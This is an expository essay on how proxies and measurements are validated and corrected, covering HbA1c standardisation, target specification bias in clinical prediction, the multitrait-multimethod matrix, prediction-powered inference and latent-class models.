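Laboratories once got noticeably different HbA1c results from the same blood. This became a serious problem in 1993, when a large American trial found that intensive treatment, which lowered HbA1c, reduced damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves in type 1 diabetes. Doctors wanted results they could compare with the trial's, so an American program adjusted other methods to agree with the trial's method. This achieved comparability in Regnault's sense, but the trial's method turned out to count some other substances along with HbA1c.

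An international federation of clinical chemists later began from a definition of the measurand, which was haemoglobin with glucose attached at one particular end of its beta chain. In the federation's reference method, an enzyme cuts off a short piece at that end, and chemists measure how many of the pieces carry glucose. The new results, in thousandths of all haemoglobin, relate to the old percentages by

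old result = 0.0915 × new result + 2.15

A patient at the usual threshold for diabetes measures 4.8 percent by the new method and 6.5 percent by the old one. Both results are correct because the methods measure different quantities. The quantities are so closely related that doctors can convert one into the other and keep using the evidence from 1993.

A reference method like this is too slow for routine work, so hospital analysers depend on reference materials, which are samples with a known value. These materials can be poor proxies for patients' samples, because a manufacturer may freeze or dry the blood, or add preservatives, and an analyser may then respond to it differently from fresh blood. A reference material is *commutable* if the same amount of the measurand in the material and in patients' samples "produces the same measurement response in different measuring systems" (Miller,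 2019, *Understanding and Implementing Commutability*).

Suppose an analyser reads HbA1c correctly in fresh blood, but a preservative in the calibration material makes it read 55 mmol/mol when the material contains 50. A technician who trusts the material will multiply every result by 50/55. A patient whose true value is 50 will get a result of 45.5, which is below the threshold for diabetes. Calibration would have made the analyser less accurate, even though the records would show a complete chain of calibrations.

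To test for commutability, laboratories measure the material and a set of patient samples by two methods, then check whether the material shows the same relation between the methods as the patient samples do. One common test accepts a material if it falls within the range where another patient sample would probably fall. Nilsson and colleagues point out that a material can pass this test without being close to the typical patient sample. A material with a bias exactly at the limit has about an even chance of passing. They add that failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't prove it, which was also the difficulty with Prentice's criterion in small trials.

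All this work makes HbA1c results trustworthy as measurements of HbA1c, but it can't establish how HbA1c relates to anything else. If a disease destroys red cells early, their haemoglobin has less time to pick up glucose, so even a perfect HbA1c result will make the patient's average glucose look too low. Lowering HbA1c also doesn't guarantee a longer life. In the ACCORD trial, reported in 2008, intensive treatment lowered HbA1c in people with type 2 diabetes, but 257 people in the intensive-treatment group died, compared with 203 in a standard-treatment group of about the same size. HbA1c is both a well-specified measurand and a surrogate endpoint, and each role requires different evidence.

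### The outcome under a treatment nobody has given yet

Tal (2023) argues that medical prediction has a problem like that of the atomic clocks. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Rich Caruana worked on models to help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. A neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying. Doctors suggested that this was because they considered patients with asthma to be in particular danger and often sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive.

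Suppose that on an ordinary ward, 20 percent of patients with asthma and 10 percent of other patients would die, and that intensive care lowers the death rate for patients with asthma to 5 percent. If every patient with asthma goes to intensive care and the others stay on the ward, a model that predicts a 5 percent risk for patients with asthma and 10 percent for the others is exactly right. But a hospital that used it to send home the patients at lowest predicted risk would start with those with asthma, who most need to stay.

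The doctors wanted to know how likely each patient would be to die if all of them received the same care, but the records showed who died under the care they actually got. Tal calls this fault *target specification bias*. It was present even though the deaths were counted correctly and death was the right kind of outcome to record. A better label would help when cost is used in place of illness, but none exists here because nobody can record what would have happened under different care. More data from the same hospital would contain the same pattern.

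Diagnosis has the same problem. A doctor deciding whom to test for skin cancer wants to know what a timely test would find. Black patients in the United States tend to be diagnosed with skin cancer at a later stage, so a model that reproduces biopsy results may underestimate their risk early on, even if every biopsy is correct.

Tal proposes correcting this as metrologists do. Doctors and developers should first state what has to remain equal in the imagined scenario, such as the treatment each patient receives. They should then form and test hypotheses about how actual care differed from it. Models that people can interpret can help, as they did with asthma, and so can statistical methods for estimating causes. Finally, developers should report accuracy relative to the imagined scenario, with a margin of uncertainty.

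The physicists could vary the density of their atoms and watch the frequency change, but doctors can't withhold intensive care from patients with asthma to see how many die. If every such patient went to intensive care, the records can't show how they would have done on a ward. If a few did not, they were probably the ones with the mildest asthma, and the comparison would make ward care look too safe. A randomised trial can solve this where doctors don't know which treatment is better. Otherwise the estimate depends on assumptions about how patients would have done under a treatment they didn't receive, and Tal acknowledges that methods for reporting such estimates are at an early stage.

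An insurer, a doctor and a patient may also disagree about which scenario matters, and Tal recommends consulting them all. Tal also argues that correcting this bias can make a model both fairer and more accurate, contrary to the common view that improving one means sacrificing some of the other. This is convincing for asthma. In harder cases, though, if accuracy means closeness to outcomes in a fair world, people who disagree about fairness will also disagree about which model is accurate.

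Some users want to forecast what will actually happen. A manager estimating how many intensive care beds the hospital will need next winter should use a model of patients under their usual care, because for that purpose the records measure the target itself.

### Constructs without a strong theory

Psychologists have their own methods of calibration. The Rasch model, for example, treats each answer to a test question as a contest between the person's ability and the question's difficulty:

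log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Here p is the chance of a correct answer. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance, and someone one unit above it has a 73 percent chance. If people's answers fit this pattern, psychologists can put questions and people on a common scale. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a good fit doesn't show what the test measures. Answers to a timed test of English comprehension might fit very well because the test measures how fast people read. To rule this out, psychologists need evidence that connects the scores to comprehension in particular.

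Physicists could draw on theory for this step. They can calculate how far heat or a magnetic field will shift a clock, and subtract the shift. Psychologists have no comparable theory for calculating how many points a wish to appear cheerful adds to a happiness score. Physicists could also produce the same temperature repeatedly by melting ice, whereas no procedure reliably gives a person a known amount of happiness.

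Regnault also lacked a good theory of heat, which gives some hope for measurement in psychology. Questionnaires may be like the early *thermoscopes*, which showed whether one thing was hotter than another but had no scale, and psychologists may in time turn them into something like thermometers. Larroulet Philippi's *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* considers the objection that some attributes may not be quantities at all. One person can be happier than another without being happier by any definite amount. This is still disputed, but Regnault's example offers less hope than it seems to, because his air thermometers agreed to within a fraction of a degree, while psychologists are often satisfied when two measures of the same construct correlate at 0.7.

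Values also enter earlier, in deciding what to measure. In the 2013 essay, Tal doubts that successive improvement can stabilise measures of well-being as it did measures of temperature, because what they should capture depends partly on ethical questions that vary with the setting. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt make a related point about concepts such as poverty, which lack sharp boundaries and change with context. One family may have a low income but own its home, while another earns more but can't afford to heat a rented flat. Which is poorer depends on whether the question is about income, wealth or living conditions, so Cartwright and Runhardt recommend several measures instead of a single number. A metrologist would say that poverty has a large definitional uncertainty, which a more accurate survey of either family's finances would not reduce.

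## Testing and correcting a proxy when some of the target can be observed

Evaluators without a theory like the physicists' can still test a proxy for particular faults. If they can observe the target in a few hundred cases, they can also estimate the proxy's average error and correct for it.

### Several traits, several methods

Kelley and Krey (1934) assessed schoolchildren's characters using classmates' ratings and a word-association test. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) arranged the correlations in a matrix of traits and methods. This is the part on courtesy and honesty, with reliabilities in brackets.

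| | Courtesy, classmates | Honesty, classmates | Courtesy, test | Honesty, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, classmates | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, classmates | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlate at 0.74, almost as closely as repeated ratings of honesty. But classmates' honesty ratings correlate at only 0.12 with the test's honesty scores. A researcher who checked one classmate rating against another would have found strong agreement, much of it probably due to how well classmates liked each child.

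Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

- Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially.
- They should correlate more than measures of different traits by different methods.
- They should also correlate more than measures of different traits by the same method.
- The traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method is used.

Courtesy fails the first three. Its correlation across methods is only 0.13, slightly below the correlation of 0.14 between courtesy on the test and honesty as judged by classmates, and far below 0.74.

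Some of this is random error, since the word-association test was very unreliable. Correcting for attenuation, by dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, raises the 0.13 to 0.27. But it also raises the 0.74 to 0.91, so the method still matters far more than the trait.

The same thing happened with laboratory animals. When both were measured by how much an animal ran in a wheel, hunger and thirst had a correlation of 0.87, about as high as the correlation between repeated wheel measurements of hunger (0.83). Hunger measured in the wheel had a correlation of only 0.48 with hunger measured by an obstruction box.

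The original matrix uses raw correlations and has no significance tests. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, fix both problems by measuring each trait with several questions, estimating what the correlations would be without random error, and testing whether the same-trait correlations are higher on average than the others. More elaborate statistical models separate traits from methods, but they often fail to produce usable estimates, even on simulated data built to suit them.

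A measure can meet all four requirements and still be wrong. Suppose classmates and teachers both judge honesty by how often a child gets caught. Their ratings of honesty will agree, and will differ from their ratings of courtesy, but both groups will rate a dishonest child as honest if the child hides it well. Campbell and Fiske thought researchers could hope only for "relative validity", meaning evidence that measures of a trait share something beyond the method. The matrix can't show that what they share is the trait.

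### Does the algorithm predict the wrong outcome better?

The matrix requires at least two measures of everything. Coston proposes a test that needs only one record of something the algorithm should *not* be predicting, such as race, and at least one reasonable proxy for the target, such as a student's grades. These are the impermissible and permissible outcomes. The null hypothesis is

E[L(race) − L(grades)] ≤ 0

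where L is the *loss*, a number that grows as a prediction gets further from what happened, and E is the average over the population. In words, the algorithm predicts race at least as well as it predicts grades. The test has four steps:

1. Using a separate set of cases, convert the algorithm's score into a probability of each outcome.
2. For every case in the evaluation data, calculate the loss for each outcome and subtract.
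3. Test whether the differences tend to be above zero, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which relies on their signs and the order of their sizes.
4. If they do, conclude that the algorithm predicts the permissible outcome better. If not, the result is inconclusive, perhaps because there were too few cases.

When a case has several permissible outcomes, the evaluator ranks all of its outcomes by loss and checks whether the impermissible one ranks worse than it would with shuffled labels.

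Coston trained a simple model to use law students' admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender, which was the outcome it predicted worst for 46 percent of students. It failed for race, which was the outcome it predicted best for 91 percent. A version trained to hide race also failed.

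The result for race is weaker than it looks because the size of the loss depends on how common an outcome is. In these data, 93 percent of students were white. Someone who knew nothing else about the students could give each a 93 percent chance of being white and have an average loss of 0.25 on the logarithmic scale Coston used. Giving each a 50 percent chance of above-median grades would result in an average loss of 0.69. A model with no information about race could therefore fail the test. Converting scores into probabilities, which Coston presents as a way to put the losses on a common scale, doesn't remove this difference.

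The AUC, which doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, supports Coston's conclusion about the first model. It was 0.89 for race and between 0.63 and 0.76 for the permissible outcomes. The evidence against the version trained to hide race is less clear. Its scores correlated 0.10 with race and between 0.14 and 0.21 with the permissible outcomes, so it may have failed mainly because nearly everyone was white. Comparing each loss with the loss from guessing the base rate would be a fairer test.

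Coston also tested COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible outcome. The test couldn't establish that COMPAS predicted re-arrest better than it predicted being under 25 (p close to 1), and it narrowly failed to establish that COMPAS predicted re-arrest better than it predicted being Black (p = 0.0255, against a threshold of 0.025). The result for age has the same weakness as the result for race among law students, since far fewer defendants were under 25 than were re-arrested. Even if COMPAS had clearly passed, re-arrest could still be a poor proxy for crime, as Coston acknowledges.

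### Removing what a valid method would need

Coston's test uses the same logic as a placebo control. If patients feel better after taking a sugar pill, improvement after taking the real pill isn't enough to show that the drug works. Economists similarly check whether a law seems to have had an effect before it passed.

An evaluator can also test a proxy by removing the information a valid method would need from the inputs and checking whether the method still scores well. The Mirage study did this with a chest X-ray benchmark, and a model that received no X-rays ranked first.

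A low score without the X-rays would have shown much less, because a model that recognises only the hospital's marker at the edge of the image would also fail. To rule out reliance on the marker, an evaluator has to remove smaller pieces, such as the marker alone or the lungs alone. Removing anything can also disrupt a model simply because the input looks odd, so the evaluator should compare the result with the effect of removing a similar amount of the image at random.

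Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, applied this comparison to scores that developers might use to find prompts on which two chatbots disagree. One score measures how different the first 50 characters of the two replies are. The proxy is whether exactly one of these openings contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot". The target is whether exactly one chatbot refuses, according to a judge who reads both replies in full. On one set of 450 prompts, the score's AUC was 0.985 against the proxy but only 0.592 against the target.

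Stock openings affected both the score and the proxy. One chatbot often began with "Here's a thinking process", even when it then refused. When Weon and Kang deleted the stock openings from responses to a larger set of 1,319 prompts, the AUC against the proxy fell from 0.866 to 0.596. Deleting the same number of characters at random lowered it by only 0.042. The AUC against the target was near 0.5 throughout, so the score was of little use for finding real disagreements, even before the deletions.

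Computing the proxy from the part of the reply that the score doesn't use prevents the two from depending on exactly the same words. It doesn't make their errors independent, because the opening of a reply helps predict what comes later. In a test on 2,000 factual questions, the proxy was whether the text of the right answer appeared. The score's AUC was 0.697 against the proxy computed from the same 50 characters the score used, and 0.634 against the proxy computed from the rest of the reply. Against correctness, the AUC was 0.513, close to chance.

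Weon and Kang applied the full audit to 20 settings and could reach a verdict in only seven. Five raised no concern, one was doubtful and one was a clear failure. All 20 involved the same two chatbots, so we can't infer from these results how common the problem is. Of 11 evaluations based mostly on other teams' published data, only three had enough material publicly available for anyone to recompute the proxy on separate text.

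### Correcting the average

The tests so far can show that a proxy is faulty, but not how far it is off. To measure the error, an evaluator needs a *gold-standard sample*, a set of cases with known values for both the proxy and the target, or the best available measure of the target.

Suppose a health service wants to know what share of 10,000 patients recovered after treatment. Software reads the doctors' notes and marks 80 percent as recovered. Doctors then examine another 200 patients, picked at random from the same population. The software marks 79 percent of these as recovered, but the doctors find that only 68 percent are. The software is therefore too optimistic by 0.79 − 0.68 = 0.11, and the corrected estimate is

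0.80 − 0.11 = 0.69

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea for modern machine learning. For averages, as the paper notes, the method is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used. The paper extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. The method requires no assumption about how the software works or how accurate it is.

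The uncertainty has two sources, the proxy's average in the large group and its average error in the small one. The groups are separate, so their variances add:

standard error = √(variance of (P − T) / 200 + variance of P / 10,000)

To calculate the first variance, we need to know how often the software and the doctors disagree, as well as the averages. Suppose the software marked 26 patients as recovered who were not, and missed 4 who were. This matches the average error, (26 − 4)/200 = 0.11. Since P − T is 1 for 26 patients, −1 for 4 and 0 for the rest, its variance is 30/200 − 0.11², or 0.138. The variance of P is 0.80 × 0.20, or 0.16. The standard error is then √(0.138/200 + 0.16/10,000), or 0.027.

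| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone, 10,000 patients | 0.80 | 0.004 | 0.79 to 0.81 |
| Examinations alone, 200 patients | 0.68 | 0.033 | 0.62 to 0.74 |
| Both combined | 0.69 | 0.027 | 0.64 to 0.74 |

The software alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval is centered on the wrong value. The combined estimate is about as precise as one based on examining 308 patients, so using the software has saved the doctors about a hundred examinations.

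Examining 800 patients instead of 200 would halve the standard error, but adding more patients without examining them would hardly help. With ten million patients, the standard error would still be 0.026, because nearly all of it comes from the 200 examinations. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) makes the same point in general terms and derives formulas for deciding how many cases to measure properly.

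A bad enough proxy makes the combined estimate worse than the examinations alone. If the software had wrongly marked 43 patients as recovered and missed 21, its average error would still be 0.11, but the standard error would be 0.039. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by choosing how much weight to give the proxy:

estimate = 0.68 + λ × (0.80 − 0.79)

Setting λ to 1 applies the full correction, and setting it to 0 leaves the software out. The best value is about 0.7 for the better software and 0.2 for the worse, which brings the standard errors to 0.025 and 0.032.

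Researchers have to estimate λ from data, which can make confidence intervals less reliable when few cases have a gold-standard measurement. *No Free Lunch* (2025) tested this on small samples of galaxy images. When researchers used the same cases to choose λ and make the correction, their 95 percent intervals contained the true value less often than intervals based on the gold-standard cases alone. Choosing λ on one part of the sample and applying it to another largely solved the problem.

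The software must also not have been trained on the same 200 patients, or it will do better on them than on everyone else and the correction will be too small. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, call this "double-dipping" and show with data on house prices that it makes confidence intervals too narrow. A milder version of the problem may become common as AI makes measures easier to produce. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement in the Age of AI*, expect this change to shift the difficulty from building a measure to choosing among many. If the health service tries fifty programs on the 200 patients and keeps the one with the fewest errors, that program's low error count will be partly due to luck.

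The correction gives a more accurate average, but it doesn't show the doctors which of the 10,000 patients the software got wrong. Its accuracy also depends on the examinations. If doctors tend to call patients recovered too soon, the corrected figure will be too high.

### When the 200 are not typical

Suppose the doctors invite patients to be examined, and those with mild illness are more willing to come. Half of the 10,000 patients have mild illness, but 80 percent of the 200 examined do. The software overstates recovery by 5 percentage points for mild illness and by 35 points for severe illness. Its average error among the 200 is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 35 = 11 points, as before. In the whole population it is 20 points, so the true recovery rate is 60 percent. The corrected estimate of 69 percent is 9 points too high, and its interval, 64 to 74 percent, excludes the true rate. The software's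 average is 79 percent for the 200 and 80 percent for the whole population, so comparing the two would not reveal the problem.

If the health service has recorded how ill each patient was, it can weight the two groups equally and get the right answer. It could also examine more of the severely ill, since the software makes most of its mistakes on them, and adjust the weights afterwards. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) develops methods for such samples. It adds that researchers must first decide which population they want to describe. For instance, the share of abusive comments may differ greatly between comments that moderators reviewed and those they didn't.

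Weighting works only if the examined patients are typical of others with the same recorded characteristics. If people who feel well are more likely to attend, however severe their original illness, weighting by recorded severity will not correct the resulting bias. Song and colleagues found that when the chance of observing the target depends on the target itself, every method they tried was biased, including one that ignored the proxy and used only the gold-standard cases.

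A correction can also go out of date. Suppose doctors later adopt a note template that includes the phrase "recovering well". The software now marks 84 percent of patients as recovered, and the health service subtracts 11 points again to get 73 percent. If the software's error has grown to 15 points, the true rate is still 69 percent, and the apparent improvement comes entirely from the template. The health service could discover this only through a new round of examinations.

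### Errors that better measurement can't fix

Even a perfect measure of the recorded outcome may not give the quantity an evaluator needs. Guerdan and colleagues draw a causal diagram connecting the information about a person, the decision someone made, the target and the proxy, and they use it to identify five ways labels can go wrong. The last column of the table lists what a gold-standard sample can do about each.

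| Problem | Example | Would a gold-standard sample help? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | Records show arrests, not crimes | Yes, if anyone can observe the crimes |
| Intervention effects | Tutoring stops a student from failing, so the student looks low-risk | Not unless some similar students had no tutoring |
| Selective labels | Courts see re-arrests only among people they released | Not for the people they detained |
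| Selection bias | Judges released mostly people with certain characteristics | Yes, with weights, if records include those characteristics |
| Confounding | A social worker acted on a phone call that isn't in the data | Usually not, unless someone randomises the decision |

The first problem can arise anywhere, but the other four arise only when the decision affects the outcome, as it is usually meant to. The target is then often what would have happened under a different decision, as it was for the pneumonia patients with asthma.

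### Choosing a check

With so many possible faults, an evaluator can easily apply the right correction to the wrong problem. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe software that Meta uses to decide which checks to run and in what order. It works through four questions:

1. Is the gold-standard sample representative? If not, reweight it or collect a better one.
2. Does the proxy track the target case by case? If its probabilities are off, recalibrate them. If it can't rank cases correctly, find another proxy.
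3. Does the proxy give the right average? If not, apply prediction-powered inference.
4. Does the relation hold across different experiments, places or periods? If it varies unpredictably, widen the intervals.

The fourth resembles the validation of surrogate endpoints across trials.

Meta tried to estimate how many accounts on a messaging platform were running scams. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 accounts, mostly from a queue of suspicious ones, and 31.9 percent were scams. Reweighting these accounts to resemble the whole platform cut the estimate to 3.0 percent. Prediction-powered inference, the best-known correction, lowered one proxy's estimate only from 13.9 to 10.7 percent when the accounts were not reweighted first, because it then relied on the proxy making the same errors on ordinary accounts as on suspicious ones.

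The 3.0 percent isn't reliable either. Ordinary accounts were so rare in the queue that a few of them had to represent a very large number of others. In a sample of 100, if one case has 99 times the weight of each of the rest, the sample is only about as informative as four equally weighted cases. Darmon and colleagues therefore treat 3.0 percent as the best available estimate, not as the true figure. After reweighting, the three candidate proxies caught only 17 to 32 percent of scam accounts, and the team rejected all of them.

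A second case had a better outcome. Meta's financial risk team had to wait at least 60 days to learn how an experiment affected losses from customers who don't pay, so it built a model to predict the result immediately. In 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, the predicted and actual effects had an R² of 0.82 and pointed in the same direction 23 times. Predictions of the size of the effect in a new experiment were poor. The team now uses the model to decide whether an effect is good or bad, but waits for the real figures when the size matters. Four wrong directions out of 27 is still a lot, though the slow outcome is itself noisy and may account for some of them. (Darmon and colleagues altered the published figures slightly to protect confidential data.)

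They also prove that correcting a proxy that is already accurate on average makes the estimate worse. In the recovery example, if the software had no average error, its own standard error would be 0.004, much smaller than the 0.027 after correction. But a small sample can't establish that the average error is zero. With 200 examinations, a real error of 3 percentage points would go undetected about four times in five. Skipping the correction is safe only when the gold-standard sample is large enough to have found any error that matters.

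### Without a gold standard

Sometimes nobody can observe the target in even one case. For example, doctors may have several tests for an infection but no way to tell for certain who has it. *Latent-class models* estimate how accurate such tests are from the pattern of their results.

Three yes-or-no tests can produce eight combinations of results. The shares of patients with each combination must add up to 1, so only seven of the shares are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the share of patients infected and, for each test, how often it detects an infection and how often it correctly gives a negative result. The seven shares are generally enough to find the unknowns, as long as the tests do better than chance.

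The latent class model works only if the tests make their mistakes independently, given whether the patient is infected. Suppose all three tests also react to a harmless virus that 10 percent of people carry, and nobody has the dangerous infection. The tests will all be positive for the same 10 percent, so the model will estimate that 10 percent of people are infected and that all three tests are nearly perfect. A latent class is whatever the tests have in common, which here is the harmless virus. Three tests provide only enough data to fit the model, with none left to check the assumption. A fourth test would make a check possible, but the check wouldn't reveal the problem if that test reacted to the same virus.

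The Hui-Walter method, which Guerdan and colleagues also list, needs only two tests because it uses them in two populations with different infection rates. This gives six facts from which to estimate six unknowns. The method also assumes that each test is equally accurate in both populations, which is doubtful if one population is hospital patients with advanced disease and the other is healthy volunteers.

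An evaluator who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can do a *sensitivity analysis*, which replaces a single assumption with a range and reports how much the answer changes. Return to the software that marked 80 percent of patients as recovered, and suppose that no one can examine them. If s is the share of recovered patients it marks correctly, and f the share of others it wrongly marks as recovered, then

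true recovery rate = (0.80 − f) / (s − f)

Suppose experts are confident that s is between 0.95 and 1 and that f is between 0.10 and 0.45. The recovery rate could then be anywhere from 64 to 82 percent. The software's own interval of 79 to 81 percent is much narrower because it assumes the software makes no mistakes.

One can also work out how inaccurate the proxy would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues did this for claims about whether risk scores are fair, by calculating how much error in the arrest data would overturn them. If the health service says that at least 70 percent of patients recovered, the claim holds as long as the software marks no more than a third of the patients who did not recover as recovered. The data can't show whether the error rate is that low, but a doctor who has read a few hundred of the notes may have a good idea.
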